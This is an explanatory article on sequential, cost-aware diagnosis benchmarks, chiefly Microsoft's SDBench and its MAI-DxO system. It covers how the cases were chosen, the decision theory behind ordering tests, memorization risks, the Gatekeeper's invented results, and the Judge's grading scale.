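# Step-by-step diagnosis benchmarks with priced tests, built from published medical cases

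## What a step-by-step diagnosis test with prices is

A step-by-step diagnosis benchmark measures how well a doctor or an AI system can diagnose a patient when they have to ask for the information they need. Each exercise comes from a published medical case. The test-taker reads two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and finally names a diagnosis. The benchmark records whether the diagnosis was right and how much money was spent reaching it. The main example is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which a team at Microsoft made from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark along with the team's own AI system.

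### One case, from the first question to the bill

One case concerns a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitizer. Like every exercise, it opens with a case abstract, a few sentences that all test-takers receive at the start. The abstracts reveal little. Another case's abstract gives only a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on the lung images, and a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9%.

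Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) act as a panel of doctors. In the sanitizer case, it listed a poison taken inside the hospital among the possibilities in the first round, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any test. The simulated patient admitted having taken some. The system then ordered tests for toxic alcohols, which showed raised acetone, and gave the correct diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

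OpenAI's model o3, given the same case and a short, plain instruction, suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned the patient. It ordered tests including a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. Nori and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their system's strengths, so although it shows how an exercise runs, it is a poor guide to how often the two approaches give different results.

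An exercise has three roles. The diagnostic agent is the physician or AI system being evaluated. At each turn, it chooses to ask one or more questions, order one or more tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. The Gatekeeper is a language model that has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. The Judge is another language model, which grades the agent's diagnosis against the published one.

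A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Sequential diagnosis means choosing each question or test based on the earlier answers, and deciding when to stop. A transcript published by Nori and colleagues shows the list changing. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around her heart and vessels. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that scars organs) first, Erdheim–Chester disease (a rare build-up of certain white blood cells in the tissues) second, and lymphoma third. It ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4 and some routine blood work. The IgG4 level was normal, so IgG4-related disease dropped to third place and Erdheim–Chester disease moved to first. The system waited until then to order a biopsy, which costs more and is harder on the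 patient.

### Where the cases come from

The NEJM cases are clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). In a CPC, a doctor receives a hard case without the diagnosis and reasons through it before an audience. Someone, usually a pathologist who has examined the tissue, then gives the diagnosis. Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, made these conferences a regular teaching exercise in the early twentieth century. The journal, then named the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, began printing the hospital's conferences in the 1920s, and the series continues as *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*.

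People building diagnostic computers could use these cases as a ready-made exam. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, said they used them because the cases are difficult and the write-ups contain enough detail for a computer to analyse. The computer's diagnosis can also be compared with those of humans, because the write-ups record what the hospital's own clinicians thought and what the invited discussant concluded.

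Their program, INTERNIST-1, covered about 500 diseases. Miller and colleagues kept 19 of the first 42 cases of 1969, choosing those whose main diagnoses were all in the program. They entered the findings given to the discussant, leaving out the pathology. The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. Dropping more than half the cases makes the program look somewhat better, since doctors can't exclude patients whose diseases aren't in the textbook. The researchers acknowledged this and warned against using CPCs to validate a program for clinical use. They meant the trial to show the program's strengths and weaknesses and give a rough estimate of its skill.

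Researchers later gave the same series to language models, mostly showing them each case all at once. According to Nori and colleagues, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) condensed each case into a summary and asked the model for ten possible diagnoses; Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2024) also started from a fixed summary, and asked for a differential diagnosis and the best next test.

This tests medical knowledge, and the request for a next test touches on the choice of investigations, but someone else has already gathered most of the information. A full write-up includes the results that mattered, and a reader can infer from an unusual test that the treating doctors suspected something unusual. A model that reads the write-up never has to think of asking about hand sanitizer. Because it has all the information from the start, it also can't order a pointless scan or settle on an answer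 too early. And it can hedge by listing ten diagnoses instead of committing to one.

### Choosing a test by its expected benefit

The theory of what a good agent should do in such an exercise is much older than language models. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) applied symbolic logic, probability and value theory (roughly, weighing outcomes by how good or bad they are) to how physicians reason. Computers of the time could not use these methods step by step because, according to the later commentary *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, they only processed jobs in batches, which ruled out any back-and-forth with a doctor.

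By 1967 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a computer that could hold such an exchange, and *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described a program for it. The program must be given in advance how common each disease is, how often each finding occurs in each disease, what each test costs, and the loss from each possible mistake. After each new finding, it updates the probability of each disease by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability by how likely the finding is in that disease, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It then compares two kinds of expected loss.

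Write p(j) for the current probability of disease j, and L(i, j) for the cost of deciding on disease i when the patient really has j. The loss from deciding now is that of the least bad decision:

D(p) = the minimum over i of Σⱼ L(i, j) × p(j)

The loss from ordering a test with price c, and deciding afterwards, is the price plus the average loss that remains once the result r is in:

T(p) = c + Σᵣ P(r) × D(p after r)

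The program asks for the test with the lowest T if that T is below D. Otherwise, it stops and gives its diagnosis.

Gorry tried this on twelve real patients with bone tumors, using nine tumor types and 32 possible tests. Whenever the program selected a test, a person supplied the result from the patient's case history, which is very nearly what the Gatekeeper does. Gorry concluded from a larger set of trials that sequential diagnosis can substantially reduce the number of tests. However, the prices in the bone tumor trial were arbitrary, with one unit for any test and 100,000 for any mistake. At that ratio, there is little reason to stop testing while a result might still change the diagnosis.

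Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, presented the method to medical readers, and a companion paper applied it to congenital heart disease. They assigned different costs to different misdiagnoses. Borst (1999), in a commentary on that work also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, gives the example of 1,000,000 units for calling a malignant tumor benign and 100,000 for calling a benign one malignant. Borst also quotes their view that any measure of diagnostic performance should be based on the total cost of tests and misdiagnoses. SDBench adds up the cost of questions and tests, but it assigns no cost to a wrong diagnosis and reports accuracy separately.

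An example shows why that missing price matters and why a weaker test can be the right one to start with. Suppose a patient has either disease A (60% probability) or disease B (40%). Without any test, the best guess is A, which is right 60% of the time.

A $500 test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, which here means it points to A in 90% of patients with A and to B in 90% of patients with B. Following its result is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 90% of cases. A $50 test has 75% sensitivity and specificity, so following its result is right in 75% of cases. The $500 test raises accuracy from 60% by 30 percentage points, at about $17 per point, while the $50 test raises it by 15 points, at about $3 per point.

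That does not settle the matter, because a doctor may care a great deal about the remaining points. But the cheap test need not be the last one. If it points to A, the probability of A rises from 60% to 82%, and the doctor might reasonably stop. If it points to B, the probability of B is only 67%, and the $500 test is much more useful. The cheap test points to B in 45% of patients, so this plan costs $50 + 0.45 × $500 = $275 on average. It gives the right answer in 85.5% of cases, provided the two tests make their errors independently. Suppose further that a correct diagnosis is worth $4,000:

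| Plan | Average cost | Correct | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say A at once | $0 | 60% | $2,400 |
| $50 test only | $50 | 75% | $2,950 |
| $500 test only | $500 | 90% | $3,100 |
| $50 test, then the $500 test only if the first points to B | $275 | 85.5% | $3,145 |

If only one test is possible, the $500 test is the better choice. If a second step is allowed, starting with the $50 test is modestly better. Running the $50 test after the $500 test is worthless, because even a contrary result would leave the same disease most likely.

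This result depends on valuing a correct diagnosis at $4,000. The cheap test is the best first step if a correct diagnosis is worth between roughly $333 and $5,000. Below that range no test is worth buying, and above it the doctor should go straight to the $500 test. For many serious diseases $5,000 is surely too low, so the example doesn't show that starting with the cheap test is best in general. In the sanitizer case, the cheap first step was a question that happened to be decisive.

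A program that looks only one step ahead would pick the $500 test in this example and miss the better plan. But the amount of computation grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. With ten tests to choose from, there are about 30,000 possible sequences of five. Gorry ran into this difficulty and let the program's user limit how many steps ahead it looked and how many tests it considered, at the risk of missing the best plan.

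*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed what decision theory could offer AI programs that reason under uncertainty. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) described Pathfinder, a system that uses decision theory to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Eric Horvitz, who worked on both papers, also co-authored SDBench.

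Such systems did not spread widely. Nori and colleagues attribute this largely to the labor of collecting, from experts, the probabilities that link each finding to each disease. A language model needs no such table and can take on any case described in words, but nobody can read off its probabilities to check whether it picked the best test. SDBench instead measures how often the agent was right over many cases and how much it spent.

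### From preprint to public release

Microsoft posted the SDBench paper, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in June 2025 as a preprint, a version shared before outside reviewers have approved it. The journal *Science* published the reviewed paper in October 2026. Microsoft then released the benchmark for others to run, with a second set of cases drawn from hospital records with patients' identities removed. The code and five invented practice cases are openly available, but the NEJM cases require a license from the journal, and the hospital records require credentials and training.

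## Choosing the cases

SDBench began with the 304 NEJM teaching cases, and the 2026 version added 325 patients who had been admitted to hospital from an emergency department. All of the benchmark's accuracy figures come from these patients, so it matters how Microsoft chose them.

### The journal cases

Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases that NEJM published between 2017 and 2025, so they could not drop the ones their system handled badly. Miller and colleagues had instead selected cases to suit INTERNIST-1. The diagnoses in the NEJM set range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a teratoma (a tumor that can contain several kinds of tissue).

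The articles are several pages long, so the Gatekeeper can answer many requests from the text. The cases are also difficult, which had become necessary because language models were by then scoring so well on multiple-choice medical exams that the scores barely distinguished one model from another.

The team used 248 of the cases to develop MAI-DxO and set aside the latest 56, from 2024 and 2025. It ran no version of the system on those 56 until it had settled its methods. This guards against overfitting, which means tuning a system so closely to the cases at hand that it does worse on others. MAI-DxO does not retrain the language model inside it, but the team could still overfit the instructions. For example, if a run missed a poisoning and the team added a reminder to ask about poisons, the score on that case would rise even if the reminder didn't help on other cases.

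The main accuracy figures for AI systems in the 2025 preprint cover all 304 cases, about four-fifths of which were open to the developers. The physicians saw only the 56 hidden cases. Nori and colleagues also report the AI results separately for the open and hidden cases, and those results matter for the question of memorization below.

In the public release, Nori and colleagues now divide the cases into train, validation and test splits. Developers may use the train split as they like, and published results combine the other two. The release page doesn't give the size of each split, but the *Science* paper still reports on 304 NEJM cases, as a passage quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) confirms. Any NEJM training cases must therefore be additional to the 304, which are presumably still the old 248 and 56. This arrangement is cleaner for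 an outside team than Microsoft's own was in 2025, provided the team develops only on the train split. For Microsoft, the 56 cases have lost some of their value as a hidden test, because its team has known its results on them since 2025.

### The emergency department cases

Microsoft added the second set to test its system on a different kind of clinical problem, according to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026). The patients come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023).

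Microsoft drew 488 patients from this very large pool. It used 325 for the published scores and 163 for development, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). All of them were admitted to hospital from the emergency department, and Microsoft left out patients who went straight to intensive care. Each record had to contain an identifiable complaint as a starting point for the exercise and a final diagnosis as its answer.

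The final diagnosis in the hospital record serves as the true one, which is weaker evidence than the NEJM set usually offers. In a CPC, a pathologist has typically examined tissue, and the article's authors and editors have reviewed the case before publication. A hospital record contains what the treating team believed when the patient left. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 emergency cases for Microsoft and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). With so few cases reviewed, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 29%.

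If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, an agent that diagnosed every patient correctly would still lose points. If the reviewers picked the 71 at random and all 71 are among the 325 scored patients, about 47 of the other 254 would have a wrong reference diagnosis, and the agent would score about 86%. This estimate is rough because the reviewers may have picked the cases that seemed most doubtful, in which case the rest have a lower error rate. Some corrections may also have been too small to change a grade, and an agent can get credit for making the same mistake as the record.

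Still, the calculation affects how to interpret the scores. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that on the emergency cases MAI-DxO did barely better than the same model with a plain prompt, and that with the newer GPT-5.5 both scored around 85%. Microsoft explained this by saying that gains shrink as a system approaches the theoretical maximum. Errors in the reference diagnoses would put that maximum below 100%, which would be consistent with Microsoft's explanation.

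The emergency records also differ from teaching cases in that they are, according to Nori and colleagues, closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital to tell whoever treats the patient next what happened. The writer of a CPC expects readers to try to solve the case, and so includes the findings they need and many normal results that rule things out. A doctor writing a discharge summary doesn't expect readers to solve anything, and may just state that the patient had a kidney infection and give the two results that mattered. When an agent asks about something the record leaves out, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, called a synthetic finding. This will probably happen more often with the emergency records than with NEJM cases.

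Both sets draw on work that human doctors had already done, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* pointed out. Those doctors decided which tests to run and which answers to write down, so the real findings in each file are the ones they thought worth having. Both sets also rely heavily on a single city, Boston, although the NEJM series includes some patients from elsewhere, such as the man in Argentina.

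### Zebras and horses

The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. A system could do well on them by knowing many rare diseases and still do badly in a clinic where colds cause most coughs. When Microsoft announced its 2025 results, The Stack asked in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" The question refers to the advice medical students get to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, because a common disease is the likelier explanation for most symptoms.

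An agent can gain from knowing where the cases come from. A fever with cloudy lungs is usually ordinary pneumonia, but a leading journal seldom has reason to publish such a case. An agent that favors unusual diagnoses will therefore score higher on SDBench, but the same habit would lead to needless scans and biopsies elsewhere. Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO on 248 of these journal cases, so its instructions could unintentionally favor unusual diagnoses.

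The more serious part of the objection is that some kinds of patients are missing from the set altogether. Nori and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that none of the NEJM patients is healthy or has a benign condition. They add that they do not know whether the system's gains carry over to everyday illness, and that they could not measure false positive rates, meaning how often the system names a disease that the patient does not have.

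Suppose an agent correctly names a certain disease in 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly names it in 2% of those who don't. If one in 1,000 patients has the disease, then among 100,000 patients, 100 have it and the agent names it in 80 of them. It also names the disease in 1,998 of the other 99,900. So of the 2,078 patients the agent diagnoses with the disease, only 80 have it, or about 4%.

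The same agent looks very different when the disease is more common among the patients it sees:

| Share of patients with the disease | Correct calls per 100,000 patients | False calls per 100,000 patients | Share of calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 82% |
| Everyone | 80,000 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is a case set in which every patient has the disease. The agent scores 80% on it, with no false positives because none are possible. An agent that diagnosed the disease in every patient would score 100% on this set.

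SDBench is not quite as limited as the last row, because its patients have many different diseases. If an agent diagnoses lymphoma in a patient who has Erdheim–Chester disease, the Judge marks this false positive for lymphoma as wrong. An agent that called everything lymphoma would fail almost every case. But the NEJM set cannot show how often an agent would find a serious disease in someone with a pulled muscle or a passing virus. It also never rewards an agent for concluding that nothing much is wrong and that testing should stop. If anything, the baseline prompt that Nori and colleagues gave to ordinary language models discourages stopping early, because it tells the model to make sure it asks enough questions and orders enough tests to reach a diagnosis.

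The 2% in the example is an assumption, and MAI-DxO's real rate could be much lower. A careful agent would also consider how rare the disease is before naming it, as Gorry's program did. But nobody can rely on the rate until someone measures it, which requires a set that includes healthy patients.

### How far the emergency cases answer the objection

The results on the emergency set do answer the part of the objection about rare diseases. Nobody chose these patients because they would make a good article, and many have conditions that any hospital doctor sees regularly. When physicians could use reference materials, they diagnosed 47% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% of the journal cases, but MAI-DxO still did considerably better than they did. If its advantage had come only from knowing rare diseases, the gap should have nearly closed.

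The set helps much less with false alarms, because doctors had already judged every patient in it ill enough to admit to hospital. It doesn't include, for example, the person who went home after two hours because their chest pain turned out to be indigestion. Microsoft also required a final diagnosis, which probably removed many of the patients who were admitted for observation and left without an explanation. It excluded direct admissions to intensive care as well, which removed some of the sickest patients.

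Selecting admitted patients also makes serious diseases look more common than they are among everyone who comes to the emergency department. Suppose the disease from the table affects one in 1,000 of those people. If doctors admit a quarter of them, including everyone who has the disease, it will affect four in 1,000 admitted patients. About 14% of the agent's diagnoses of the disease will then be right, up from 4%, even though the agent has not improved, because the doctors have already screened out many patients without the disease.

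Patients who went home are excluded, probably because their records contain too little. Johnson and colleagues list vital signs, triage notes and medication lists among the contents of the emergency database, and a patient who leaves after two hours may have little else on file. The Gatekeeper would have to invent most of the answers. Often there would also be no confirmed diagnosis, only the fact that the patient didn't return, and some of those patients will have gone to another hospital.

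The number of patients would also be a problem. In the example, one in 1,000 patients has the disease. For even half of the agent's calls to be right, it could wrongly name the disease in no more than about 0.08% of the others. To show with reasonable confidence that an agent's false-call rate is that low, a tester would need roughly 3,700 patients without the disease and no false calls among them. If all 325 emergency patients were free of the disease and the agent never named it, the tester could rule out only false-call rates above about 0.9%. At that rate, only 8% of the agent's calls would be right. Adding a few dozen healthy patients to the benchmark would therefore expose an agent that constantly makes false calls, but it would not establish that a good agent is safe to use for screening.

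Nori and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress would require sets of cases in which each disease is as common as it is in real life. The emergency set is a fairly large step toward that in the kinds of illness it contains, but it does not include people who turn out to be well.

### Cases a model may have read before

If a language model was trained on a case, its score on that case may partly measure memory. The NEJM articles are behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them in some form. In the 2025 study, they told the physicians not to use search engines, partly because the original cases are accessible online and a search could turn up the answer. A company collecting training text could have found the same pages.

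A model might recall a published case from the abstract that opens the exercise. For the patient in Argentina, the abstract includes his age, fever and respiratory failure, all of which are also in the article's title. A model trained on the article could name the disease at once. It could also ask exactly the questions that lead to the diagnosis, which would be much harder to detect because it would look like excellent reasoning.

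The usual defense against memorization is to compare each case's publication date with the model's training cut-off, which is the date of the latest text in its training data. A case that the journal published after the cut-off cannot have been in those data, which is partly why Nori and colleagues hid the most recent cases rather than a random selection. If a system relied on memory, its accuracy should fall on cases published after the cut-off.

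AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 hidden cases than on the full set, and MAI-DxO kept its lead over plain prompting. In a side experiment on the hidden cases, MAI-DxO running on the model o3 got 83.9% right (47 of 56). The version without a spending limit got 81.9% right on all 304 cases. This is good evidence that memory does not account for most of the score.

This comparison is weaker evidence against a modest boost from memory. With only 56 newer cases, the margin of error on a score of 84% is about ten points either way, so memory could have added five points on the older cases without a detectable difference. The newer cases may also have been easier. Comparing physicians' scores on the two sets could have helped check this, but the physicians worked only on the 56 newer cases.

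A figure caption in the preprint describes the test cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text claims only that a majority were published after the models' cut-offs. Whether that holds depends on the model's cut-off. The journal numbers its cases within each year and had reached number 18 of 2025 by late June, when Microsoft posted the preprint. So at most 18 of the 56 hidden cases can be from 2025, and at least 38 must be from 2024. For a model whose training data ran to the end of 2024, fewer than a third of the hidden cases would be new. At the journal's usual pace, a majority would be new only if the cut-off fell before about the autumn of 2024.

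One case in the preprint avoids the problem. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on the case of the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness on the day the journal published it, 26 June 2025, so no model could have seen the article. A single case cannot give an accuracy rate, but the method is sound, and anybody with access to the journal could repeat it for each new case.

The set becomes less useful as newer models are released, because they may have read the cases in training. Microsoft also ran the cases with GPT-5.5, which Punto Informatico dates to April 2026. By then the journal had published every case in the set. Companies normally stop collecting training text some months before a release, so a few of the latest cases might still have been new to GPT-5.5, but the 56 can no longer be treated as unseen, as they were for o3. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 got about 72% of the journal cases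 right, compared with 79% for the older GPT-5. This is a hint against heavy memorization, since a model with later training data would have had more chance to read the cases, but only a hint, because the two models differ in many other ways.

SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* notes that the paper does not cover the newest models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5. These models may have been trained on some or all of the NEJM cases. There were 18 new cases in the first half of 2025, which suggests fewer than 40 a year, and a score of 80% on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 12 points. A tester can use a large set that may be in the model's training data or a small one that cannot be, but reporting both, with the new cases marked separately, would be better than either alone.

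The emergency cases date from 2011 to 2019, before any current model's cut-off, so comparing dates can't rule out that a model saw them in training. Restricted access makes it less likely that the text has ended up in a general collection of web pages. This protection depends on everyone with access keeping to the data use agreement, and the set has no group of recent patients that could be used to check whether they have.

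## Answering requests and grading the diagnosis

In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the Gatekeeper, which supplies the evidence, and OpenAI's o3 as the Judge, which grades the diagnosis. A mistake by either model can change the score, even if Microsoft chose the cases well.

### How the Gatekeeper handles a request

The Gatekeeper's case file includes the final diagnosis, and physicians devised the rules for what the Gatekeeper may reveal. For each request, it searches the file and returns only what a clinician could have learned from that exact question or test. An agent that orders a chest X-ray should get the X-ray result and nothing about the CT scan described in the article's next paragraph.

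The agent has to order specific tests. The Gatekeeper returns a result for a "CBC" (a complete blood count) but politely refuses an order for "blood work." If it accepted vague orders, it would have to choose the tests itself, using a file that includes the diagnosis. An agent could then get the right tests by ordering "whatever tests would settle the diagnosis."

The Gatekeeper also does not interpret results. In the case of the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, it gave her IgG4 level as 62 milligrams per deciliter, with a normal range of 4 to 86. MAI-DxO had to infer that IgG4-related disease had become less likely. The strictest rule covers pathognomonic findings, which establish a diagnosis on their own. The Gatekeeper reveals one only if the agent requests the exact test that shows it, so the agent usually has to suspect the disease already.

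The rules leave some room for interpretation. Imaging is supposed to stay hidden until the agent orders it, but in the third round of the same transcript, MAI-DxO asked the patient whether she had had any scans in the past few months and what they had found. The Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from two CT scans and an MRI, including thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

This is defensible, since a real doctor would ask about earlier scans and could read the reports. However, the MRI was only about a day old, and a teaching case doesn't clearly separate scans the patient arrived with from scans that belong to the work-up. An agent that asks about past imaging can get the findings for the price of a conversation, while another agent pays for the scan.

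### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

In pilot runs, physicians and language models often asked for information that wasn't in the articles. The Gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this gave clues away, because an agent could infer from a missing result that it had departed from the treating doctors' workup.

Suppose an agent thinks diseases A and B are equally likely, and a specialized test for A appears in the write-up in 80% of cases where the answer is A and 10% of cases where the answer is B. If the Gatekeeper has a result, the probability of A rises from 50% to 89% before the agent reads it. If the reply is "Not Available", the probability drops to 18%. An agent could go through a list of specialized tests and learn a lot just from which ones had results.

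Answering "Not Available" was also unfair to doctors who took a different but sensible route, because they would order reasonable tests and get no results.

Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result whenever the case file lacked one. These results must be consistent with the rest of the case, and the agent gets no sign that they are invented. The public release works the same way.

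The Gatekeeper may have to invent much of what it tells an agent. In the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, Nori and colleagues labeled each response as real or synthetic for readers, although agents never see the labels. Of the 21 responses, 12 are labeled synthetic (nine of the 15 answers to questions and three of the six test results). A single case can't establish the usual rate, but more than half of the responses in this one went beyond the source, even though it was a full journal article.

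Some of these answers mix invented and real details. For example, the patient's list of medicines is labeled synthetic, but it includes a diuretic, which fits a real finding that a higher diuretic dose had reduced her swelling.

Some of the most important evidence was also synthetic. MAI-DxO moved Erdheim–Chester disease to first place after receiving an invented normal IgG4 level. Before ordering a biopsy, it wrote that foamy cells with the marker CD68 and without the marker CD1a would prove the disease, and the invented biopsy result showed exactly that. Invented leg X-rays showed the symmetrical bone hardening typical of the disease.

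A genetic test on the tissue was real and found a mutation common in Erdheim–Chester disease. MAI-DxO might well have reached the right diagnosis from the real findings alone, but the steps it took depended on results written by a language model that had the correct diagnosis in its case file.

### When an invented result is too helpful, or misleading

Real tests are sometimes wrong. A biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and some people without IgG4-related disease have a high IgG4 level. A Gatekeeper that invents results to fit a known diagnosis probably tends to produce the textbook result, so tests would be more reliable in the benchmark than in a hospital.

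The earlier example with two diseases shows how much this could matter. The best plan there used both tests, cost $275 on average and was right 85.5% of the time. If the file contained neither result and the Gatekeeper always invented one that fitted the published diagnosis, an agent that ordered only the $50 test would be right every time and would look cheaper and more accurate than any real doctor could be.

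This is the extreme case, since the Gatekeeper may sometimes invent an inconclusive result and many of the important results are in the files. To know how large the effect is, someone would have to compare how often invented and real results from the same tests point to the correct diagnosis.

An invented result can also lead an agent away from the right answer. Suppose the treating doctors found a lymphoma with a lymph node biopsy, and an agent orders a bone marrow biopsy instead. Lymphoma spreads to the marrow in only some patients, and the article gives no marrow result. If the Gatekeeper invents a normal result, a sensible agent may drop lymphoma from its list. If it invents an abnormal one, the agent gets the answer from a procedure that might have missed the lymphoma in the real patient.

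Both results would be consistent with the case, so the consistency rule doesn't determine which one to return. Unless the benchmark stores and reuses each invented result, two agents that order the same missing test could also get different results, and some of the difference between their scores would be luck.

Withholding the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper would stop it from working backward from the answer. But it might then invent a normal biopsy result for diseased tissue, which could lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis. It might be better to tell the Gatekeeper how often each test misses the disease and have it return false negatives at that rate. That would require the same kind of probability tables that made earlier diagnostic programs laborious to build.

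### The check on 508 responses

Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 508 Gatekeeper responses, some real and some synthetic. The physicians looked for clues that gave away the diagnosis, findings from tests nobody had ordered, interpretation that went beyond the result, and pathognomonic findings released too early. They flagged eight responses as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

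Eight in 508 is only 1.6% of responses, but the physicians in the 2025 study made about 14 requests per case on average, counting both questions and tests. At that rate, about one exercise in five would include a response that reviewers would flag.

Outright leaks must be much rarer. The reviewers found none in 508 responses, so the true rate is probably below 0.6% per response, and fewer than about 8% of exercises would contain one. This assumes that the reviewers noticed every leak and that leaks don't cluster in particular cases. The physicians in the study and the AI systems used the same Gatekeeper, so such leaks could hardly explain the large gap between their scores.

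The check was a good test of whether the Gatekeeper follows its rules, but it was not designed to test whether the invented results were accurate. A reviewer looking for leaks would have no reason to object to a perfectly typical biopsy result, because the agent ordered the biopsy and the text contained no interpretation. A reviewer might also miss a normal result that misled an agent, since each response can look fine by itself.

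A researcher could test this fairly simply by deleting a real result from a case file, letting the Gatekeeper invent a replacement, and comparing the two. Repeating this for several hundred results would show how often the Gatekeeper gets them right and whether its errors favor the correct diagnosis. The researcher could also rerun some exercises with the invented results in place of the real ones to see whether accuracy changes.

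It would also be useful to know whether agents can tell invented results from real ones. If invented results are wordier or more typical, for example, an agent might learn to recognize them and so get the same clue that "Not Available" used to provide.

The 508 responses also date from before Microsoft added the emergency cases. The Gatekeeper probably has to invent more of its answers for those cases, so the low rate of problems in the 2025 check may not apply to them.

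### What a text simulation leaves out

The 2026 study still used a Gatekeeper in place of patients. IBTimes UK pointed out that this leaves out the uncertainty and communication difficulties of a real consultation, where patients may hesitate or not mention a symptom at first.

In the sanitizer case, for example, the simulated patient admitted swallowing the sanitizer when MAI-DxO asked. A real patient might well deny it out of shame or confusion, and a doctor would then have to decide whether to believe them. The question was still a good one, because few people would think to ask it, but its value in the benchmark depends on the patient answering honestly.

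The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, much like a medical record. In the first round of the other transcript, MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her main problems in her own words. The reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "polydipsia". A patient would more likely say that she couldn't breathe lying flat and was thirsty all the time, perhaps after talking at length about something else. Someone had already put her account into medical terms and removed the irrelevant details.

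Physical examination works the same way. The agent asks about a finding and reads the answer, so it doesn't have to hear a faint heart murmur or judge whether a swollen belly contains fluid. When MAI-DxO asked about joint pain, the reply included "swan-neck deformities", a bending of the fingers seen in rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor would have had to look at the patient's hands and recognize the pattern.

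The agent never reads an image. It gets a written description of the scan, so a radiologist has already found the abnormality and decided it was worth mentioning. Nori and colleagues list images as a possible future addition, which would be a large change because many diagnostic errors begin when nobody notices an abnormality on a scan.

Finally, the simulated patient never refuses a test. A real patient may not want a needle biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, or may be too ill to lie still in an MRI machine. In the benchmark, the biopsy result arrives in the next message, and the patient doesn't get worse while waiting for it. This omission matters most in the emergency cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and test availability.

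These omissions make the exercise easier for everyone, but probably not equally. Physicians spend years learning to examine people and to notice when an account doesn't make sense, and SDBench gives them no chance to use those skills, whereas language models routinely work with text. But doctors also miss murmurs and misread scans, and the format protects them from those mistakes, so it isn't clear how restoring the omitted parts would change the gap between physicians and AI systems.

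Nori and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to measure accuracy and cost, and they describe the Gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient. They contrast this with a study of AMIE, a conversational medical AI, by Tao Tu and colleagues (2025). That study also assessed qualities such as empathy. An oracle answers every agent by the same rules, which actors playing patients would find hard to do over thousands of exercises.

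### How the Judge grades a diagnosis

When comparing the agent's diagnosis with the published one, the Judge treats accepted synonyms, such as "Hodgkin lymphoma" and "Hodgkin's disease", as equivalent. Simple text matching would work poorly because doctors often describe the same disease in different words.

The Judge has the full case file and a set of grading instructions that physicians wrote. It compares five things:

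- the core disease
- its cause
- its place in the body
- how specific the diagnosis is
- how complete it is

It then assigns a grade from 1 to 5, with particular attention to whether any difference would change the patient's care.

| Grade | Meaning | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version with no wrong or unrelated additions | Yes |
| 4 | The right core disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong; care would be largely the same | Yes |
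| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or a correct diagnosis with an unrelated one added | No |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance; would send the work-up in the wrong direction | No |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; would probably lead to harmful care | No |

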